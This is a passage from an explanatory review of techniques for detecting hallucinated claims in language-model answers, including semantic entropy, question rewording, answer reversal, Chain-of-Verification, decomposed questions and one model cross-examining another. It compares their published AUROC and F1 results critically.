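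Farquhar and colleagues reported the larger test in *Nature* in 2024. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (three versions of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) and five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, a model wrote a main answer at a temperature of 0.1, which was the claim being checked, and ten more answers at a temperature of 1 to calculate the entropy. GPT-4 judged whether the main answer matched the reference answer. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

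Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was:

| Detector | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

If one picks a wrong and a right answer at random, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about four times out of five. This rate was between 78% and 81% for every model family and size tested. Having models decline the questions with the highest entropy improved accuracy on the remaining ones.

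The detector in the second row, P(True), shows the examinee its own sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples before asking it to judge the main answer. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could become more competitive with very capable models, so the advantage over it may be smaller today than in 2024.

This test counted all wrong answers, including persistent errors, so the method probably does better than 0.79 on unstable errors alone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unstable errors are a principal kind of error. They argue that the trained classifier did worse even though it can in principle find other kinds too. This argument is rather weak, since the classifier may have done worse because it was a poor detector, whatever the mix of errors. The mix also depends on the questions. Some of these questions come with a passage for finding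 the answer, but the models had to answer them from memory.

### Breaking long texts into claims and questions

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Generating each sentence again doesn't solve this. One new sentence might be about a person's family and the next about their profession, and the difference would reveal only that the model is unsure what to mention first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

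1. A language model splits the text into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, without using the specific facts in it.
3. The examinee answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. For each question, the software computes the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

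This avoids the problem with the sentence about Leeds, because every new answer has to address the claim. But GPT-4 often declined to answer such questions, so Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum uncertainty to any question for which more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

The researchers tested the procedure on short GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but are not well known. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers labelled false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But when they discarded the 20 percent of claims that each method scored as most likely to be false, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). With only 45 false claims about 21 people, a small difference could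 easily be due to chance.

Most of the procedure's mistakes came from writing the questions, because some missed the obvious point of a claim. The examinee can also still copy earlier errors, because its prompt for each question includes the part of the biography that comes before the claim. A false statement there can influence all three answers.

With so few answers, the entropy formula can also give a more suspicious score to a claim with more support. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the split is 3–1 and the entropy is 0.56. If one of the three supports the claim instead, the split is 2–2 and the entropy rises to 0.69. An examiner judging a particular claim would do better to count the answers that disagree with it, as SelfCheckGPT does.

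The procedure also takes many queries, about 140 for one short biography, not including the comparisons of meaning. The biographies averaged about 440 characters and seven claims, and each claim takes two requests for questions and 18 answers.

### Temperature

Wang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, at different temperatures on four sets of questions. The table shows the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy with ten samples.

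| Temperature | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 | 0.63 |

At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the samples are the model's preferred answer, whether it is right or wrong. At 2, the samples become incoherent even when that answer is right. Kuhn and colleagues found that many of OPT's answers at a temperature of 1.5 were nonsensical combinations of words from the paragraph it was given. The entailment model could not group these reliably, and its accuracy fell from over 92 percent at lower temperatures to 61 percent.

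The best temperature in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments was 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and didn't find the method very sensitive to such details. The table suggests that the choice between the two hardly matters. It may matter more for other models, because the same temperature has less effect on a model whose top token scores far higher than the rest.

Other sampling settings affect how much answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues sampled each token from the 50 most likely, narrowed to the top ones that together made up 90 percent of the probability, which excludes most of the nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues tried combining random sampling with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and favours the most probable ones. The answers became much more alike, and the AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

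### Number of samples

If a model gives an alternative answer with probability p each time it is asked, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in M samples is 1 − (1 − p)^M. An alternative that comes up 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of appearing in 10 samples and an 88 percent chance in 20. In the earlier example, a model gave the wrong target for the drug sotorasib 27 percent of the time, so 10 samples would reveal the disagreement 96 percent of the time.

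Additional samples mainly expose rare alternative answers, which are weaker evidence of an error. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and found no significant improvement after ten. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with three models, going from ten to 20 samples doubled the computation and raised the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy by between 0.008 and 0.018. For the smallest Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, though, the AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.767.

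### The entailment test

The model that compares the answers can also make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand for each of two question sets, and about 93 percent were right for TriviaQA and about 95 percent for CoQA. Because of these mistakes, the groups can depend on the order in which the software processes the answers.

A correct judgement that two answers differ in meaning can still be unhelpful. Farquhar and colleagues' method separated the exact date of BSkyB's digital launch from the year alone. If seven of ten answers gave the date and three gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.61, not far below the 0.80 of a 7–2–1 split among three incompatible answers. The model would appear uncertain even though all ten answers were consistent. The entropy of the exact wording, usually the worse detector, correctly indicated no error in this case.

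For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule because their small entailment model tended to miss cases of entailment. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" belong together. But this rule can hide contradictions. "1998" is also compatible with "3 March 1998", so if "1998" is the first member of a group and the software compares later answers only with that member, both conflicting dates can end up in the group.

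A better entailment model takes more computation. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which can do this quickly. In the main *Nature* experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a commercial model whose judgements agreed well with people's. Each question then required up to 90 further calls to that model.

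### Later refinements

Some later work compares the samples differently without drawing more of them. *SelfCheck-Eval* modifies the word-count version of SelfCheckGPT, in which a correct word can look rare because the other passages use a synonym. It represents each word as a vector and adds together the probabilities of all words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (identical directions give 1). Passages that say "doctor" then increase the probability assigned to "physician", if the two vectors are close enough. However, words with different meanings can also have similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts, as neighbouring years or the names of rival clubs do, and a fact checker needs to tell these apart.

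Wang and colleagues do without the entailment test. While a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*. They take one hidden state from the middle of the network at the end of each of the ten answers and combine them into a matrix. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ_i, which measure how far the hidden states extend in different directions, convert them into shares p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j, and calculate

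effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is the same e^H as before, with directions in place of groups of answers. It is 1 if all ten hidden states point the same way, and 10 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. Two answers that differ slightly in meaning can count as partly different, whereas semantic entropy puts them either in the same group or in separate ones.

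Effective rank improves only slightly on semantic entropy. Its average AUROC across four question sets was 0.002 to 0.005 higher, depending on the model, which is less than the gain from doubling the number of samples. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, semantic entropy was better for two of the three models. Effective rank is somewhat faster, averaging 9.5 seconds per question compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, and generating the ten answers took nearly all of the 9.5 seconds. But it needs access to hidden states, so users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply it.

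Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid resampling by measuring how much the hidden states changed from layer to layer within a single answer. This gave an AUROC of about 0.57, barely better than chance.

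## Rephrased, reversed and decomposed questions

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, resampling won't expose the error, but rewording the question sometimes will. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" in three samples. Twice it explained that 7 and 13 divide 3691, and once that 7 and 19 do, but 3691 is prime. It answered yes to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and to two other rewordings of the question.

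Rephrasing a question changes the probabilities of the model's answers, while repeating it only draws more samples from the same distribution. Suppose a model answers wrongly 98 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent of the time under another. Ten answers to the first wording would all be wrong 82 percent of the time, so an examiner who only repeated the question would usually mistake the error for a persistent one, even though it depends on the wording. A single answer to the second wording would expose the conflict 60 percent of the time.

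### Rewording the question

SAC3, which stands for "semantic-aware cross-check consistency", works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, and the software discards any that the model then judges to have a different meaning.
2. The examinee answers each rewording once.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original question and claim. It gives 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.
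4. The average of these numbers is the score.

The comparison has to include the questions because opposite answers can agree. "No" in reply to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?" means the same as "yes" in reply to "Is 3691 prime?" If P₀ is the original pair, P_j is the pair for rewording j, C is the 0 or 1 from the comparison and k is the number of rewordings, the score is

Z_Q = (1/k) Σ_j C(P₀, P_j)

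The full version adds a second model, which answers both the original question and the rewordings. Comparing its answers with the claim in the same way gives two further averages, Z_M for the original question and Z_QM for the rewordings, and the total is

Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

The weight λ reflects confidence in the second model, and Zhang and colleagues mostly set it to 1. At that setting, if seven of the examinee's ten new answers conflict with the claim, the second model rejects the claim under the original wording, and eight of the second model's ten other answers conflict with it, the total is 0.7 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.5 out of a possible 3.

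The most striking results come from 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular college. With equal numbers of true and false claims, resampling had an AUROC of 0.66 on the prime numbers and 0.56 on the senators, while rewording the questions raised these to 0.99 and nearly 1. But every number in the test was prime, and the researchers wrote the claims, so all the true claims were "yes" and all the false ones "no". An examinee that answered yes to every rewording would have perfectly separated the true claims from the false ones without knowing anything about prime numbers. The senator questions have the same weakness, since the right answer was always no.

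In a second, more informative test, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-3.5's own answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, and from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches. They labelled about 250 answers from each set by hand. The second model was Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, NQ-open |
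| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording, examinee only | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model only | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Examinee and second model | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording the questions added about seven points on both datasets. The second model helped on HotpotQA, where it answered the questions better than GPT-3.5 did, but added nothing on NQ-open. Most of the benefit of rewording came from the first few questions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

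A second model can also make detection worse. On a version of the senator test with only false claims, rewording with GPT-3.5 alone caught 97 percent of them, and adding Guanaco reduced this to 86 percent because Guanaco declined to answer many of the questions. The formula doesn't explain this drop, since adding terms that are never negative can only raise a claim's score. At the same threshold, the version with Guanaco should have caught at least as many false claims. The researchers probably rescaled the total before applying the threshold.

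### Restating the answer and its opposite

MetaQA rewords the answer rather than the question. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) base the method on *metamorphic relations*, a software-testing term for rules about how a program's outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same result for 143 degrees, because the two sines must be equal.

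The examinee first gives a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan". It then writes several sentences that mean the same ("The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball") and several that mean the opposite ("The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball"). In separate prompts, the same model judges whether each sentence is true, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the claim is true, the model should confirm the restatements and reject the opposites. Verdicts that don't fit this pattern raise the score, which is averaged over all the sentences and ranges from 0 to 1.

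Including the opposite of a claim protects against a model that agrees with whatever it reads. Such a model would confirm every restatement, so a test that used only restatements would pass any claim. But the model would also confirm both that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan and that it is *not*, and this contradiction would show that one of the verdicts is wrong.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT gave a false answer to a legal question and mostly repeated it when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a suspicion score of only 0.1. MetaQA gave it 1.0, because ChatGPT did not confirm the answer in any of its new forms.

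Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on four models and three sets of questions. MetaQA's F1 was between 0.15 and 0.37 higher, depending on the model, mainly because it caught more of the false answers. On Mistral 7B's answers, MetaQA averaged an F1 of 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT 0.205, but even 0.435 is a poor score for a detector. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, 51 percent of Mistral's answers were wrong, so a program that rejected every answer would have had an F1 of 0.68 there.

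### Recovering the question from the answer

An examiner can also work backwards. A film's real cast usually identifies the film, whereas an invented cast may point to a different film or to none. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, use this to check answers:

1. The examinee sees a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?", and answers it.
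2. The software reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and puts the examinee's answer at the end.
3. One or more models continue the pattern by writing the missing question, five times each, at temperatures that rise from 0.6 to 0.92.
4. An embedding model turns the original and recovered questions into vectors. If their average cosine similarity is below 0.91, the software flags the answer.

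The researchers chose the 0.91 threshold by looking at similar and dissimilar pairs in a separate collection of questions, so they did not tune it to the test. But two questions that differ only in a year may have very similar vectors, as with the word vectors in SelfCheck-Eval.

Yehuda and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2 on film casts and on the authors and publication years of books, with 3,000 questions each. They counted a cast as wrong if its overlap with the reference list was below 80 percent. GPT-3 got 37 percent of the casts wrong, and the smaller Llama 2 got 87 percent wrong. The table gives the AUROC for SelfCheckGPT and for two versions of the new method.

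| Examinee and task | SelfCheckGPT | Examinee recovers the question | All three models recover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, films | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the examinee recovered its own questions, the average gain over SelfCheckGPT was only about 0.01, and in one case the result was worse. When all three models were used, the average gain was about 0.04. Much of the improvement seems to come from using other models, which SelfCheckGPT could not sample from, rather than from reversing the question.

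Yehuda and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. The examinee sometimes made the same mistake in both directions, recovering the original question from a false answer. A mostly correct answer could also pass, since a real cast list with one invented actor still identifies the film. A true answer can look suspicious if it fits many questions. This last problem rules out yes/no questions, because "yes" fits too many questions to recover the original.

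### Writing questions that check a draft

Rewording and reversal both stay close to the original question. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have the examinee write new verification questions about the facts in its answer. The same model carries out all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
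3. It answers these questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York City. When the researchers asked where each was born, ChatGPT correctly answered Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list kept Trump and left out the other two.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta. When it listed people with a given profession born in a given city, only about 17 percent of the names were right. When the researchers asked about each name individually, about 70 percent of the answers were right. These percentages measure different tasks, but they suggest that Llama had learned many of the facts its lists got wrong. Recalling people born in a given city is harder for the model than recalling where a given person was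 born.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied what Llama's prompt contained when it answered the verification questions. If the prompt included the draft, Llama might repeat the draft's mistakes. The table shows precision for lists of people and for lists based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. For biographies, it shows the percentage of facts that an automatic check against retrieved text found to be correct.

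| | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9% |
| Answers with the draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8% |
| Answers without the draft, all in one prompt | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Answers without the draft, one prompt each | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7% |
| One prompt each, then an explicit search for conflicts | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, by three to seven percentage points. For the biographies, hiding the draft added about three points, while explicitly searching for conflicts added nearly eight. Llama could apparently give a useful answer to a verification question and then fail to use it when revising, unless it was separately prompted to check whether the answer conflicted with the draft.

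This search can also produce false alarms. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the search with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The answer to the verification question "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" is 1836. They say the check should report an inconsistency, but both dates are correct and refer to different events.

Unlike the detectors above, Chain-of-Verification corrects the text instead of giving each claim a suspicion score. Its precision can therefore rise just because the revised text contains less. In the birthplace test, the best version reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68 and the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, removing about three quarters of the errors and a third of the correct answers. The biographies lost less, going from about 9.3 correct and 7.3 incorrect facts to about 8.8 and 3.5. Someone who only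 wants to detect errors could stop after the search for conflicts and leave the draft unchanged.

The form of the questions also mattered a little. On the Wikipedia categories, precision was 0.22 with open questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and 0.19 with yes/no questions, a small difference for a test with 55 questions. But Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. This is a concern for MetaQA, whose questions all have this form, although its opposite sentences should expose some of the agreement.

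The examinee can answer verification questions only from what it has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without external data the method may confirm a wrong answer, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Splitting the question into steps

Some questions combine several facts, and an examiner can ask for these one at a time. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was asked how many more career home runs were hit by the baseball player with the highest slugging percentage of 1954 than by the first African American in the major leagues. It answered 142. When it worked through the steps, it identified Willie Mays with 660 home runs and Jackie Robinson with 141, and gave the correct difference, 519.

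*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six collections. Each model answered every question both directly and through sub-questions. In one version it received all the sub-questions together, and in another it received them in separate prompts, with earlier answers filled in. If the two answers to a question differed in meaning, the system replied "I don't know" instead of giving the direct answer.

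For the smaller models, the sub-questions often improved accuracy a lot. Qwen2.5 72B went from 32 to 59 percent on the Bamboogle set. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly, but disagreement between the answers was still a sign of error. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 when it received all the sub-questions together. The alternative detector asks the model whether it is sure its answer is correct.

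| Question set | Direct answers correct | Both answers agree | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, "Are you sure?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bamboogle | 85% | 89% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 65% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| FRAMES | 72% | 79% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| CRAG | 65% | 82% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Mintaka | 86% | 94% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The CRAG row shows how persistent errors limit detection. GPT-5.1 got 35 percent of the direct answers wrong but gave inconsistent answers on only 18 percent of the questions. Even if every inconsistency had pointed to an error, the detector could have caught only about half of the errors, and it caught 40 percent. Asking the model whether it was sure caught some of the others, and rejecting an answer when either test failed raised the AUROC to 0.81.

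Some of GPT-5.1's disagreements may not have been caused by the sub-questions. The researchers set the other models' temperature to zero but could not do so for GPT-5.1, so its direct answers might also have differed if it had been asked the same question twice.

When a model's direct and step-by-step answers disagree, the step-by-step one isn't a safe replacement. For GPT-5.1, both answers were wrong in 67 percent of the disagreements, only the step-by-step answer was right in 15 percent, and only the direct answer was right in 18 percent. Switching to the step-by-step answer would have introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, so Madhwal and colleagues have good reason to abstain instead.

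They report that disagreement beats resampling as well, but this depends on how the examiner uses the samples. In their first comparison, the system took seven samples and abstained only if no answer appeared at least four times. This missed most errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer four times out of seven. The best rule required six or seven matching answers. When the researchers used the number of matching answers as a score, the AUROC averaged over three of the question sets was:

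| Examinee | Resampling | Disagreement with the step-by-step answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Resampling did better for the strongest of the four models. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens, with resampling using 6.5 times as many as a direct answer and the step-by-step comparison 5.6 times as many.

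The comparison also leaves out the work of writing valid sub-questions, because the researchers supplied ones they had checked by hand. When they had Qwen2.5 72B write its own, 103 of 120 sets were valid. A faulty set could create a disagreement even when the original answer is correct. Many claims also rest on a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, so they cannot be split into sub-questions.

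### The same claim under each method

One question in Madhwal and colleagues' test asks for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. The correct answer is the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles, which is 335 metres tall with its spire. Suppose a model claims it is Salesforce Tower in San Francisco, which is 326 metres tall.

| Method | Questions it might ask | When it would miss the error |
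| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC3 | "Which building is the highest in the state that contains Yosemite?" | The examinee names Salesforce Tower under every wording, and so does any second model |
| MetaQA | "Is it true that Salesforce Tower is the tallest building in the state where Yosemite is?" and the same with "is not" | The examinee confirms the first and rejects the second |
| InterrogateLLM | "Which question has the answer Salesforce Tower?" | The examinee links the tower to California and California to Yosemite, and recovers the question |
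| Chain-of-Verification | "Which state is Yosemite in?", "How tall is Salesforce Tower?", "What is the tallest building in Los Angeles, and how tall is it?" | No question leads to the Wilshire Grand Center |
| Direct and step-by-step answers | "Which state is Yosemite in?", then "What is the tallest building in California?" | The second answer is also Salesforce Tower |

Some of these methods could also reject the correct answer. California has nine national parks, so a model trying to recover the question from "Wilshire Grand Center" might ask about Death Valley or Joshua Tree, and InterrogateLLM could then flag a true claim. In the step-by-step comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly when asked directly but named Salesforce Tower when it worked through the steps, so the system would have withheld a correct answer.

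If a model has firmly learned that Salesforce Tower is California's tallest building, most of the questions in the table won't help, because they test the same claim in a different form. The questions about height are more promising because, as with the width of the Great Wall, the model may have learned figures that contradict its claim. But Chain-of-Verification generates all its questions before any are answered, and little in the draft would prompt a question about Los Angeles. An examiner that reads each answer before writing the next question could follow "326 metres" by asking whether any building in California is taller than that.

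## One model cross-examining another

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built an examiner of this kind with no extra training, using two language models that can be copies of the same model with different instructions. The models are long out of date, but the test is detailed enough to check. Some of its results are less impressive than they first look, while others hold up well.

### The three stages

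The examinee first has to make a claim. For a question such as "Where is Bailey Peninsula located?", the researchers asked the model to phrase its answer as a claim. Where the test gave a sentence with a blank, the completed sentence served as the claim. The examination then has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes its first questions. The software passes them to the examinee, whose prompt also contains the claim and the earlier exchange.
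2. The examiner reads the answers and states whether it has any follow-up questions. If it does, it writes them and the examinee answers. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. The examiner concludes that the claim is "correct" or "incorrect".

The two examiners received different instructions for the first stage. GPT-3 was told to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong. ChatGPT received a more neutral instruction to verify the claim with short background questions and continue until it was sure.

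Some examinations were very short. In one, GPT-3 had produced the claim that "Croatian composer Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb". A second copy of GPT-3 asked where Stravinsky was born, and the first answered Oranienbaum, in Russia. The second copy then asked about his parents' nationality, was told that both were Russian, and rejected the claim. Examinations averaged six or seven questions, with one or two rounds of follow-ups, so the limit of five turns probably made little difference.

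The researchers also tested a majority-vote version. They examined each claim three times, using random sampling to vary the follow-up questions, and rejected the claim if at least two of the three examinations ended in rejection. This version takes about 20 questions per claim.

### What the examiners asked

Cohen and colleagues read 48 examinations by each model to see how the examiners worked. The examples in the table come from their analysis.

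| What the examiner does | Example | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns the claim into a question | "In which year was the first Fast and Furious film released?" | About 60% of examinations |
| Repeats one of its questions in other words | Two differently worded questions about who wrote the film *Winner* | About half |
| Checks something that must be true if the claim is | For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*: "Is Ben Affleck known for directing any movies?" | 70% of the errors GPT-3 caught and 87.5% of those ChatGPT caught |
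| Splits the claim into steps | For the claim that Edmund is the second oldest child in the Narnia books: what is the birth order, what are their ages, who comes second? | About 10% of GPT-3's examinations and 75% of ChatGPT's |
| Asks for evidence | Whether any documents show that Bill Blake wrote *Cover Up* | About 30% |

Turning the claim into a question and rephrasing questions serve much the same purpose as SAC3, but they don't compare the answers systematically. Checking implications can reveal more, but the question about Affleck is a weak test. He has directed several films, so the answer would be yes even if someone else had directed *The Town*. The questions about Edmund are better, because a model that lists the children in order has to put someone in second place. Asking for evidence is the least promising, since an examinee without a search engine can only describe what the evidence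 would look like. GPT-3 did this when it invented official documents about Ronaldo's transfer.

ChatGPT was usually the better examiner, and Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because it split claims into steps more often. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of splitting claims from the effect of the difference in prompts. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that methods that look for self-contradictions are sensitive to the prompts used to elicit them.

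When the examiner wrongly rejected a true claim, the examinee had answered at least one of its questions falsely in 45 percent of cases. In the other 55 percent, all the answers were true, so the examiner must have misjudged them.

### The main results

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four collections. LAMA contains simple facts with a word or name missing, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google searches. PopQA also covers simple facts, but many concern obscure people and works. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a small open model. LLaMA did not work well as an examiner, possibly because it was worse at following instructions.

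When a model examines a copy of itself, both have learned the same facts. ChatGPT had learned many more facts than LLaMA, and 81 percent of its LAMA claims were correct, compared with 54 percent of LLaMA's. When ChatGPT examines LLaMA, it might reject a claim because the claim conflicts with facts ChatGPT has learned, whether or not LLaMA's answers are consistent.

Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with four simpler methods:

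- They asked the model whether it was sure of its claim.
- They told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure, and counted that answer as a rejection.
- They did the same with worked examples, some of which had "Don't know" as the right answer.
- They used the probability that the model assigned to its answer, with a threshold chosen to maximise F1.

They did not report the last two for ChatGPT, which often misunderstood the worked examples and did not reveal its probabilities.

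The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracy, shows the F1 of a program that rejects every claim.

| Examinee and questions | False claims | Best simpler method | Cross-examination, majority vote | Rejecting everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 19.1% | 50.7 | 80.8 | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 22.8% | 56.2 | 82.6 | 37.1 |
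| ChatGPT, NQ | 46.7% | 61.6 | 79.1 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 54.4% | 65.2 | 85.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3, LAMA | 20.2% | 56.2 | 79.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 25.8% | 60.1 | 77.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3, NQ | 49.9% | 63.4 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 56.1% | 64.9 | 76.4 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA, LAMA | 46.1% | 64.0 | 78.1 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 51.6% | 68.4 | 78.5 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA, NQ | 66.2% | 63.9 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
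| LLaMA, PopQA | 75.1% | 58.6 | 82.5 | 85.8 |

Cross-examination beats the simpler methods in every row. Cohen and colleagues highlight ChatGPT's results on PopQA, where cross-examination scored 85.4 and the simpler methods scored at most 65.2. Most of the advantage is in recall. Cross-examination caught 84 percent of ChatGPT's false claims on those questions, while asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 36 percent.

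### Comparison with rejecting everything

A program that rejects every claim has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of claims that are false. For ChatGPT on PopQA, b is 0.544, so the F1 is 0.70. Both of the simpler methods score lower than this, so cross-examination's 20-point lead over them is little evidence of how well it works. Its lead over rejecting every claim is 15 points.

Rejecting everything also beats the best of the simpler methods in every NQ and PopQA row. For LLaMA, it beats cross-examination too, by one point on NQ and three on PopQA.

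For GPT-3 on PopQA, the method that uses probabilities did seven points worse than rejecting everything. This is particularly odd because the researchers chose its threshold to maximise F1, and a strict enough threshold rejects everything, so the method should have done about as well. They chose the threshold using separate training questions, so perhaps it did not carry over to the test questions.

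These calculations assume that the accuracy figures describe the claims in the test. Cohen and colleagues filtered out ambiguous and unclear claims, which could have changed the proportion that were false. For ChatGPT and GPT-3, an appendix allows a check by giving the share of true claims that the examiner accepted. In seven of the eight cases, that share matches what the accuracy figures imply. LLaMA has no such check. On PopQA, all four simpler methods had a lower precision for LLaMA than the 75.1 percent expected from rejecting claims at random. Either all four did worse than random rejection, or fewer than 75.1 percent of the tested claims were false. In the second case, the 85.8 calculated for rejecting every claim is too high.

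Precision is more informative than F1 when compared with the share of claims that were false to begin with. Out of every 1,000 claims ChatGPT makes on PopQA, 544 are false, and the examiner rejects 84 percent of these, or 457. Since 87 percent of its rejections are right, it must reject about 525 claims in all, including 68 of the 456 true ones, or 15 percent. The table shows the same calculation for two other rows.

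| | ChatGPT, LAMA | ChatGPT, PopQA | LLaMA, PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims before the examination | 19.1% | 54.4% | 75.1% |
| False claims among those rejected (precision) | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| Share of false claims rejected (recall) | 75.8% | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Share of true claims rejected | 3% | 15% | 31% |
| F1 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 82.5 |

Precision is almost the same in all three columns, but a rejection is more informative in some than in others. For ChatGPT on LAMA, a rejection raised the probability that a claim was false from 19 to 87 percent. For LLaMA on PopQA, it raised the probability only from 75 to 88 percent, and the examiner rejected nearly a third of the true claims. F1 is nevertheless higher for LLaMA on PopQA, because a detector's F1 increases with the share of claims that are false.

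The method found errors, and it worked best where its F1 score looks least impressive. The claims the examiner accepted were also much more reliable than the rest. On PopQA, 46 percent of all ChatGPT's claims were true, compared with 82 percent of the accepted ones. On LAMA, the figures were 81 and 94.5 percent.

The method's precision for a model with fewer errors is hard to predict, because the share of true claims the method rejects varies so much. If only 10 percent of claims were false, the rates for ChatGPT on PopQA would give a precision of 38 percent, and the rates on LAMA would give 75 percent.

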